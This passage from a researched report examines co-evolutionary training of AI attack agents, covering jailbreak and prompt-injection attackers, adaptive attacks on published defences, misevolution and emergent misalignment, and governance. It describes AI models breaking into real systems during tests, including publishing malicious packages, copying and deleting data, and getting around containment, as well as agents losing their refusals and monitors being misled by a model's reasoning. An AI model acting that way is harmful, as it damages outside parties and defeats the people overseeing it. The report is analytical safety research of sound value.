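$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

An agent that succeeds in 3 of 12 attempts has a 25% chance of succeeding in one attempt and a 62% chance of succeeding at least once in three. But extra attempts don't explain the whole gain, because rewriting the instructions worked better than repeating the attempt.

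More training can also make searching over many attempts less effective. Wei and colleagues trained the model on just 33 of its own successful attempts, and it improved on new exercises from the same contest. When they trained it for twice as long, it did better on its first try at the practice exercises but worse when it had many tries, because its attempts had become too similar.

The gains were largest for targets that an attacker can reset, such as a copy of a program on the attacker's own computer. A live login page may lock an account after a few failures, so the attacker has to improve beforehand on a copy. This takes more computing, and the attacker may then get only one real attempt.

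Models have changed a lot since this study appeared in May 2025. AISI found that models released from about November 2025 could make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed, whereas the performance of many earlier models had levelled off quickly. By 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest of AISI's narrow cyber tasks, even with the smaller budget of 2.5 million tokens.

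A test of a fixed agent therefore understates what its user can achieve with it. A developer may test one scaffold with one budget, but a user can change both and keep trying until something works. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number of attempts and steps in a test until the results stop improving. AISI recommends reporting success across a range of budgets instead of as a single score. Neither set of results depends on a learning defender, so they show that attack agents have room to improve, but not that competing with such a defender would improve them.

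### Transfer to new targets

Attackers trained against some AI models often succeed against others. AdvGRPO's attacker succeeded against other models after training against a single frozen one. Pahwa and colleagues also used their method to train a jailbreak attacker and a guard. The attacker's success rate against WildGuard, a separate guard model, rose from 12.4% to 27.8%.

Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Transfer to a weaker or similar model therefore doesn't guarantee transfer to the next generation of models.

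Success across AI models is also weak evidence of success against ordinary software. Developers train language models in similar ways on similar text, so the models are likely to share weaknesses, but a flaw in a program often comes from a particular coding mistake that other programs may not contain. Some evidence also suggests that the two targets require different skills. In the study by Panfilov and colleagues, an attacker's scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy predicted its jailbreaking success better than its scores in science and engineering. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that jailbreaking depends heavily on persuasion.

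*Peer Pressure* trained separate models for code and jailbreaks. Its training method worked in both areas, but this doesn't show that an attacker's skill in one carries over to the other.

In the code experiment, the defender lost much of its skill on unfamiliar software. The defender, a trained code reviewer, was right 87.0% of the time on new exercises from the application it had trained on, but 64.8% of the time on four other applications. Guessing would have scored 50%, so its lead over chance fell from 37 points to about 15. The researchers never ran the attacker on software outside their prepared applications, so how well its skill transfers is unknown.

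EvoHunt's playbook is the best evidence that a learned attack skill carries over between programs. It shows that such transfer is possible, but EvoHunt had no opponent, so it doesn't show that competition produces it.

### The balance between attack and defence

Many defences that look strong in their original tests fail once an attacker adapts to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

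The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, used four kinds of attack. The first adjusts a prompt using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. The second trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, and the third uses evolutionary search guided by a language model. The fourth relied on human attackers, in a contest with more than 500 participants. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successful attacks by hand.

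| Type of defence | Number tested | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96–100% |
| Separate filter | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Hidden test that an attack should disturb | 2 | One bypassed every time, the other 76% of the time |

The last figure in the table rose to 95% when the attacker knew how the defence worked. Training on a fixed collection of attacks gave almost no protection. One defence trained this way had reported that a standard set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. On a selected group of scenarios, the human contestants together succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the search.

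Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, but didn't try to measure the resources needed to break it. They allowed large amounts of computing and kept the defences fixed. This is the right test for a defence that its makers plan to release and leave unchanged, but it doesn't show what happens when the defender keeps learning.

Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, the training that produced real robustness generated new attacks throughout. Co-training applies the same idea to language models, and it has helped defenders. After CoER's defender finished training, an attacker trained specifically against it, and the defender resisted nearly all of that attacker's injections. In the code experiment by Pahwa and colleagues, the co-trained reviewer was 64.8% accurate on unfamiliar applications, compared with 60.8% after training against a frozen attacker and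 59.3% after ordinary security training. Their guard against jailbreaks reduced attack success from 36.0% to 4.6%, while WildGuard reduced it to 8.9%.

Training against adaptive attacks doesn't guarantee safety, though. One of the hidden-test defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had trained in this way.

In *Peer Pressure*, the attacker's evasion rate nearly doubled against the original defenders, but it averaged 14% against the current ones, with no significant trend. The attacker improved, but the defenders kept up, so premise 4 was false in that experiment.

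Keeping up in training may still leave a defender of limited use. At one setting, Pahwa and colleagues' reviewer caught 84% of vulnerable changes and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones. If only 1% of real changes were vulnerable, the share of its alerts that were correct would be

$$\frac{0.84 \times 0.01}{0.84 \times 0.01 + 0.10 \times 0.99} \approx 7.8\%$$

A human would have to sort through the rest. An attacker's exploits don't need this if a program can confirm which ones work.

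*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) provides some evidence that extra computing favours attackers. Higher spending raised scores on Cybench, a capture-the-flag benchmark, but didn't reliably raise them on BOTS v1, in which agents investigate security incidents. On BOTS v1, the extra money often went to more searches after the agent had missed the crucial clue. The two benchmarks test different skills, so comparing them can't establish whether extra computing favours attackers in general.

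Defenders also have advantages, such as being able to search private code for flaws before anyone attacks. When AISI had several frontier models test its own systems, each found something worth fixing. Simulations of network defence also suggest that attackers lead partly because defenders are poorly trained. *Trident* (2026) reports that defenders trained only against scripted attackers had blind spots, which a trained attacker exploited. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026), learned attackers lowered defenders' scores far more than fixed ones did.

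### Old models and unpatched software

A robust new model protects only the people who use it. Older models stay in use in products and on private computers, and their weaknesses remain while attackers improve. When Wallace and colleagues replayed some of GPT-Red's attacks against several models, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones.

Panfilov and colleagues describe this problem with a curve. For a given target, let $s$ be the attack success rate and $\delta$ the gap between the attacker's and the target's general capability. Then

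$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = \alpha + \beta\,\delta$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers fitted to that target. If one increase in the gap raises the success rate from 10% to 50%, another of the same size raises it to 90%. A deployed model that never changes therefore becomes easier to attack each time someone releases a more capable open model. Extra safety training can delay this. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their general ability predicted.

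After a developer repairs a software flaw, users remain exposed until they install the repair. Suppose a flaw becomes public, the developer takes four days to write a repair, and a company takes ten more to test and install it. If attackers need ten days to build a working exploit, the company is exposed for four days. If AI cuts the repair and the exploit to one day each, but testing and installation still take ten, the company is exposed from day 1 to day 11, or ten days.

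Both sides became faster in this example, but the attacker still gained. The delay came from testing and installation, which a better defensive model may not shorten. Publishing the repair can also help the attacker, since systems such as exploit_agent use it to find the flaw. But if the developer finds the flaw first and users install the repair before it becomes public, a faster exploit makes no difference.

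### What the premises support together

Together, the premises support growth within a tested setting. Attackers have improved against unchanged opponents in both prompt injection and code review, and some of that improvement came from training. Unlimited growth would require all four premises to keep holding in the same setting, which none of these experiments shows. The largest gains on hacking exercises came from longer searches and stronger models, without a contest between attackers and defenders. The contest on real code used a fixed list of weaknesses, and its defenders kept pace with the attackers.

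The results don't establish a ceiling either, since many of AISI's curves were still rising when the tests stopped. Stronger evidence for continued growth would come from a series of increasingly large training runs with the same starting model and search budget. Researchers would then have to test each attacker on unfamiliar software, against defenders that had also kept learning.

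## Keeping control of a trained attacker

An attacker rewarded for breaking rules poses several risks. People may fail to foresee what it learns, its rule-breaking may spread to other tasks, someone may steal or rebuild it, or it may reach systems outside the laboratory. Each risk needs its own evidence, because a safeguard against one may do nothing about another. For example, an attacker could still learn to deceive its developers even if the laboratory were perfectly sealed, and training it to obey perfectly would not make it safe if someone stole it.

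### Foreseeing what an attacker will learn

Developers can't review the training data before a contest, as they could with a fixed dataset, because the attacker and defender produce it as they compete. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) lists this loss of control over training data among the features that make self-evolving agents risky.

In controlled training runs of GPT-Red, fake chain-of-thought attacks appeared only late, so a safety review halfway through would probably have missed them. GPT-Red also learned to run systematic searches with its testing tool, but this was no surprise, because Wallace and colleagues had designed the tool with such searches in mind.

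People set the goal of every exercise, and the attacker's surprises were also limited to its methods. Most attacks were text that researchers could read afterwards. From reading them, Wallace and colleagues judged GPT-Red easy to steer with a few examples or some general guidance, but they give no measurements. The evidence therefore supports worrying about unforeseen techniques much more than about an attacker with its own plans.

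Working out why a model attacked is harder than reading what it did. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. It at first concluded that the models had believed they were in a simulation, because they often wrote this in their reasoning. In September Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and wrote that it should not have relied on the models' statements. By then, its researchers had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence and measured activity inside the models. That took weeks for a handful of transcripts, and a training run produces far too many attempts to study that closely.

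Developers also may not know how capable a model is until they have built it. In August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its general-purpose model Astra might cross its "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, and on 1 September *Path to Astra* confirmed it. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

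### Whether rule-breaking spreads to other tasks

A warning sign came from Absolute Zero, which has no attacker and trains only on programming puzzles. Its developers noticed several worrying passages of reasoning in the version based on Llama 3.1. In one, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The developers called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need human oversight.

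By itself, the passage is weak evidence that training had changed the model's aims. It is text rather than a harmful action, and language models sometimes produce strange text without such training. To attribute the passage to the training, we would need to know how often the original Llama wrote similar things.

Shao and colleagues tested safety more systematically. They compared released Absolute Zero models, built on Qwen2.5, with the models they were trained from, and found that every Absolute Zero model responded less safely to harmful requests. They then repeated the training on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, testing them every ten steps. Safety tended to fall as training went on. They call this kind of unintended change "misevolution".

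Models with more safety training can also become less safe. This happened to a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model after it trained on tasks that a model had generated. Another agent learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures. Before this training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it carried out such instructions and clicked on the sites.

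None of these agents trained as an attacker, and their decline looks more like forgetting than a general tendency to break rules. Training that never rewards refusals does little to preserve them. Ordinary further training can weaken safeguards in the same way, so the before-and-after comparisons don't show that self-generated tasks are worse than tasks written by people.

An agent can also become less safe without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, based on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model, summarise useful strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repair. They then gave it harmful coding requests, with and without those strategies in its instructions.

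| | Without the strategies | With the strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% |

In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent with the strategies neither refused nor succeeded. Attack agents such as EvoHunt improve through written lessons, so a developer who checked only the underlying model would miss a change like this.

An agent can also learn from its memory to seek approval at the user's expense. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in which an agent could see past actions and the feedback they had earned. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often copied actions that had earned good feedback, even when those actions no longer suited the situation. In one case, a medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the cases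 show that the failure is possible but not how often it would arise naturally.

The closest parallel to attack training is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on insecure code misbehaves in unrelated conversations. Shao and colleagues distinguish this from misevolution because researchers choose the bad examples on purpose. An attacker's trainers also reward harm on purpose, which makes the parallel worrying. But an attacker's instructions usually describe its role, and the model may learn to break rules only in that role.

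Self-RedTeam offers some evidence for the more hopeful view, since its single model became a safer defender while also learning to attack. The model was also rewarded for safe answers, so the result suggests that such rewards can outweigh any harm from learning to attack, not that attack training is harmless. A separate attacker, like GPT-Red, gets no practice as a defender.

Wallace and colleagues included ordinary tasks in GPT-Red's training partly to preserve its honesty and its ability to follow instructions. Anthropic reports that adding exercises in good behaviour to its own models' training reduced one kind of biased reasoning, which gives this approach some support. But Wallace and colleagues present no test of GPT-Red's honesty or instruction-following after training. A useful test would compare it with GPT-5.5, its starting model, on ordinary tasks that involve no attack and on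 tasks where lying or breaking a rule would bring an advantage.

### Theft, copying and rebuilding

OpenAI has kept GPT-Red for internal use. When it announced the model, OpenAI explained that separating GPT-Red from its products keeps the model's attack skills away from hostile users, while the products still benefit from training on its attacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, writes that the company calls the model too dangerous to let anyone else near it, which is stronger than OpenAI's own explanation.

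A stolen copy of GPT-Red would be hard to neutralise because OpenAI could not add safeguards, monitor its use or switch it off, as it can with a model it hosts. OpenAI plans to train stronger versions, which would make theft more rewarding. No such theft seems to have come to light by early December 2026, so this worry is based on how bad a theft would be.

Others can learn the training method even if the model stays private. The paper by Wallace and colleagues describes the training loop, the rewards, the checks for invalid attacks and the conversion of ordinary tasks into contests. It also reports failures, such as mode collapse with a single defender. Another team could use these details to avoid some expensive mistakes.

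The GPT-Red paper doesn't supply the model's weights, OpenAI's collection of tasks or a starting model as capable as GPT-5.5, and the training used roughly as much computing as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. For now, only a few companies could rebuild GPT-Red at full strength. Many more people could train smaller attackers, but methods for doing so were already public in Self-RedTeam and AdvGRPO. Publishing the paper therefore probably helped large rivals more than small criminal groups, although the gap will narrow as open models improve.

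Secrecy also has drawbacks. Other developers can't test their models against GPT-Red, and outside researchers can't check OpenAI's claims about it. Publishing the method partly makes up for this, since a well-funded developer can build its own version.

How much secrecy helps also depends on what public models can do. It may help a good deal against prompt injection, because GPT-Red clearly outperformed GPT-5.5. It may help less against attacks on software, because OpenAI released Astra, a general-purpose model, with extra safeguards even though it had crossed the Critical threshold. Users' access to Astra's dangerous skills depends on those safeguards, not on whether a specialist attacker is kept secret.

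### Reaching real systems

AI agents have already entered systems without permission during testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in July, and the company's September assessment added a fourth. In each, a Claude model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise with a fictional target. It was told it had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, which is normal in such tests.

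| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Repeatedly described the internet as a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts | Took the internet for a replica, then stopped when it recognised the mistake |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied a company's user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
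| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Not yet analysed in depth; it had tried to abandon the task |

These incidents show what a capable attacking agent may do when its containment fails. They were not cases of co-evolution, because the models were taking tests, no defender was learning from their attacks, and nothing suggests that they had learned to attack by competing.

Anthropic found that the models repeatedly interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and accepted a risk of harm to finish the task. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was easier to restrain, and it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attacks. None of the original instructions had said which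 systems were in scope, so clearer instructions might have prevented some of the harm.

The company found no sign that the models coordinated with each other, hid their actions or pursued goals beyond the exercise. This reduces concern about hidden intentions but not about safety, since a model can do real damage while trying only to complete its task. Contest training could make a model more likely to do this, because it rewards an attacker for persisting until something works.

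Training also multiplies the opportunities for an accident. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found six of the seven runs that caused the incidents, or roughly one in every 23,500 transcripts. At that rate, a million training attempts would include about 43 break-ins. The real number could be much higher or lower, because a single setup error can affect a whole batch of attempts.

Newer models did better but still need containment. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to predict what they would do on the real internet.

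Anthropic thinks proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, but isolation can also fail. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that models in an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to contain them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a different kind of case, a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it then took a series of unauthorised actions online.

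### The dispute over training AI to hack

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, published in February, argue that defenders can't afford to leave this work to criminals. The first author also led the work on the CTF-Dojo exercises. Their case starts from the economics of crime. If an attack costs $c$, succeeds with probability $p$ and earns $v$ when it succeeds, the average profit per target is

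$$pv - c$$

Suppose an attack works on 1% of targets and earns $1,000 each time it works, for an average income of $10 per target. An attacker who spends $200 of skilled labour on each target loses $190 on average. If an AI agent reduces the cost to $2, the same attack makes $8 on average, even if the agent isn't an expert hacker. Thousands of small organisations that were never worth the effort then become profitable targets.

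Zhuo and colleagues add that the usual protections (filtered training data, refusals and monitoring) constrain people who use somebody else's model but do little against attackers who run and modify a model themselves. They argue that defenders should therefore train their own attack agents, find flaws before criminals do, and learn which flaws attackers are likely to exploit. They favour reinforcement learning in cyber ranges because it could lead to strategies that nobody has documented. Such strategies would help defenders find unknown weaknesses, but would also make the agent's behaviour harder to predict.

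They would allow such training only under three conditions:

- Developers would measure each version's attack skills and decide from the result who may use it and where.
- The agent would work only in isolated, audited ranges that keep tamper-evident records of its actions.
- Its discoveries would help to train separate defensive agents, and only those agents would leave the laboratory.

The best-known advocates of restraint are discussing advanced AI in general, not attack agents specifically. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for "extreme caution" about the rapid growth of machine intelligence, and OpenAI wants international agreement on how to decide when development should slow or stop. Anthropic supports coordinated, verifiable limits on the pace of development so that security and alignment research can keep up. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI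 fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies.

Companies have sometimes acted on this view. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities as signs of growing risk. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety.

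The case for restraint is that building an attack agent creates the danger it is supposed to guard against. The February proposal depends on isolated ranges, but since then test environments at two leading companies have failed to keep attacking agents away from real systems. If those companies can make such mistakes, a policy that encourages many organisations to train attackers will probably lead to more failures of this kind.

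Zhuo and colleagues would reply that criminals won't show the same restraint. They also argue that attackers could profit from AI even if it is unreliable, as they did from early phishing kits. The fully automated attack that Google reported in November makes this argument more convincing. They add that defenders shouldn't base their plans on the hope that AI progress will stall. OpenAI similarly describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers if defenders use it quickly.

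An advocate of restraint could answer that the window closes sooner if everyone races to build better attackers. A coordinated slowdown at the leading companies would also delay when openly available models catch up. But a slowdown works only if most of the capable developers take part, and Siddiqui notes that competitors may find it hard to agree.

The two camps overlap. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, and OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, a cybersecurity agent, on 5 November, a few months after the company began slowing other work. In practice, the camps disagree about how soon attackers would gain similar abilities anyway and whether laboratories can contain the agents they build. The case for training an attacker is strongest when the training demonstrably produces a better defender. GPT-Red's attacks helped make GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injection, and the code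 reviewers in *Peer Pressure* improved somewhat through co-training. Zhuo and colleagues report no experiment of their own showing that a trained attacker makes ordinary software safer.

They also acknowledge that it would be very hard to ensure that only responsible researchers used an expert hacking agent. Their plan to release only defensive agents would reduce the risk but not remove it, because a published repair can reveal the flaw it fixes.

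### Safeguards and what they are for

Isolation limits the harm an attacker can do if all other safeguards fail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's current practice in three stages: research, use by its own staff, and public release. In the research stage, models train without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers. The company paused its most advanced training from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access.

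Developers need a backup in case a barrier fails. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that OpenAI stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research job to halt, and the model's output stops within 35 seconds. An agent can do damage in that time, but the runs behind Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. A prompt halt would have cut them short if staff or monitoring had noticed the problem.

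Anthropic tested its monitors on records of the three incidents it had studied closely. Its new live monitors reliably caught the harmful behaviour, but a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. An attacker trained to mislead other models might be especially hard to monitor by reviewing its reasoning, so developers need checks that don't depend on what the attacker writes about itself.

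Limiting access to the attacker protects against theft and misuse. The limits cover both its weights and the services that run it, because an employee who can give it any target can misuse it without stealing the weights. A model like GPT-Red is never released publicly, so OpenAI's safeguards for customers don't protect anyone from it, and its safety depends on the controls for research and internal use.

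Staged review lets people stop before an attacker becomes more capable or gains more freedom. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further and argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would become a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. A co-evolving attacker would need repeated reviews during training, since a review at the start couldn't cover techniques that emerge later.

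Outside evaluation guards against a company's blind spots and its interest in a favourable result. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight-week investigation of the incidents. The arrangement helped even before the investigation was complete. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic's staff found a set of transcripts that the company's first search had missed, which included the fourth incident.

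### What the law reaches before release

Many of the rules for AI products don't apply to a model that its developer never releases, but some still do. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply when a model is placed on the market or put into service. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point, except for testing in real-world conditions. The preamble also excludes models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

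It is unclear how these rules apply to GPT-Red, because customers never use it but OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, which they do use. A regulator could treat GPT-Red as an internal research tool or as an essential part of developing GPT-5.6. Companies that sign the code of practice agree to manage serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the code exists to help companies comply with the Act, so it may not apply to a model that the Act doesn't cover.

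California's law, in force since January 2026, covers internal use more clearly. It applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework that covers how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models, and how they secure unreleased weights. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

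The computing total includes later training as well as the original run, so an attacker built from a large model starts with that model's total. If GPT-5.5 is over the threshold, GPT-Red is too, though a company might argue that a specialised attacker is no longer the kind of general-purpose model the law covers.

Developers still have a lot of freedom under these duties. They write their own frameworks, and the law doesn't require them to get the state's permission to train an attacker. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incidents that developers must report mostly involve death, injury, catastrophic harm or a model that deceives its developer, so they might not have to report a break-in like those at Anthropic.

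No US federal statute requires a company to get approval before training such a model. US and EU computer-crime laws apply to break-ins whether or not the attacking model is on the market. But the main offences require intent, which would be hard to prove if a test reached a real system by accident.

Small attackers can escape the AI-specific rules altogether. A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in its training data. For a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 18 trillion tokens, the figure published for the Qwen2.5 family, this gives

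$$6 \times (14 \times 10^9) \times (18 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.5 \times 10^{24}$$

That is about one-seventh of the $10^{25}$ operations at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and about 1/66 of California's threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* relies on such legal thresholds, while its older Preparedness Framework does not. A test of what an attacker can do would cover small but effective models that compute thresholds miss.
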